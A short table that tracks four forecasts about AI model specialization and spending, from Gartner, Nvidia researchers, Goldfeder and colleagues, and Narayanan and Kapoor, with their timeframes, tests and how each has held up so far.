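| Gartner, July 2025 | Foundation models will remain the largest area of model spending (model) | "Coming years" | Gartner's spending estimates | Held so far |
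| Nvidia researchers, 2025 | Small models will handle most of the work inside agents (model) | None | Share of agents' calls | Still open; use on OpenRouter moved the other way in 2025 |
| Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026 | A model that does many unrelated tasks will not match specialists at each (model) | None | Tests against the best specialist on its own task | Still open; failed for much work with text, correct so far for protein structure |
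| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | AI's effects will be gradual even if its abilities advance quickly (no claim about specialization) | None | Speed of adoption and economic change | Not a forecast about specialized systems |
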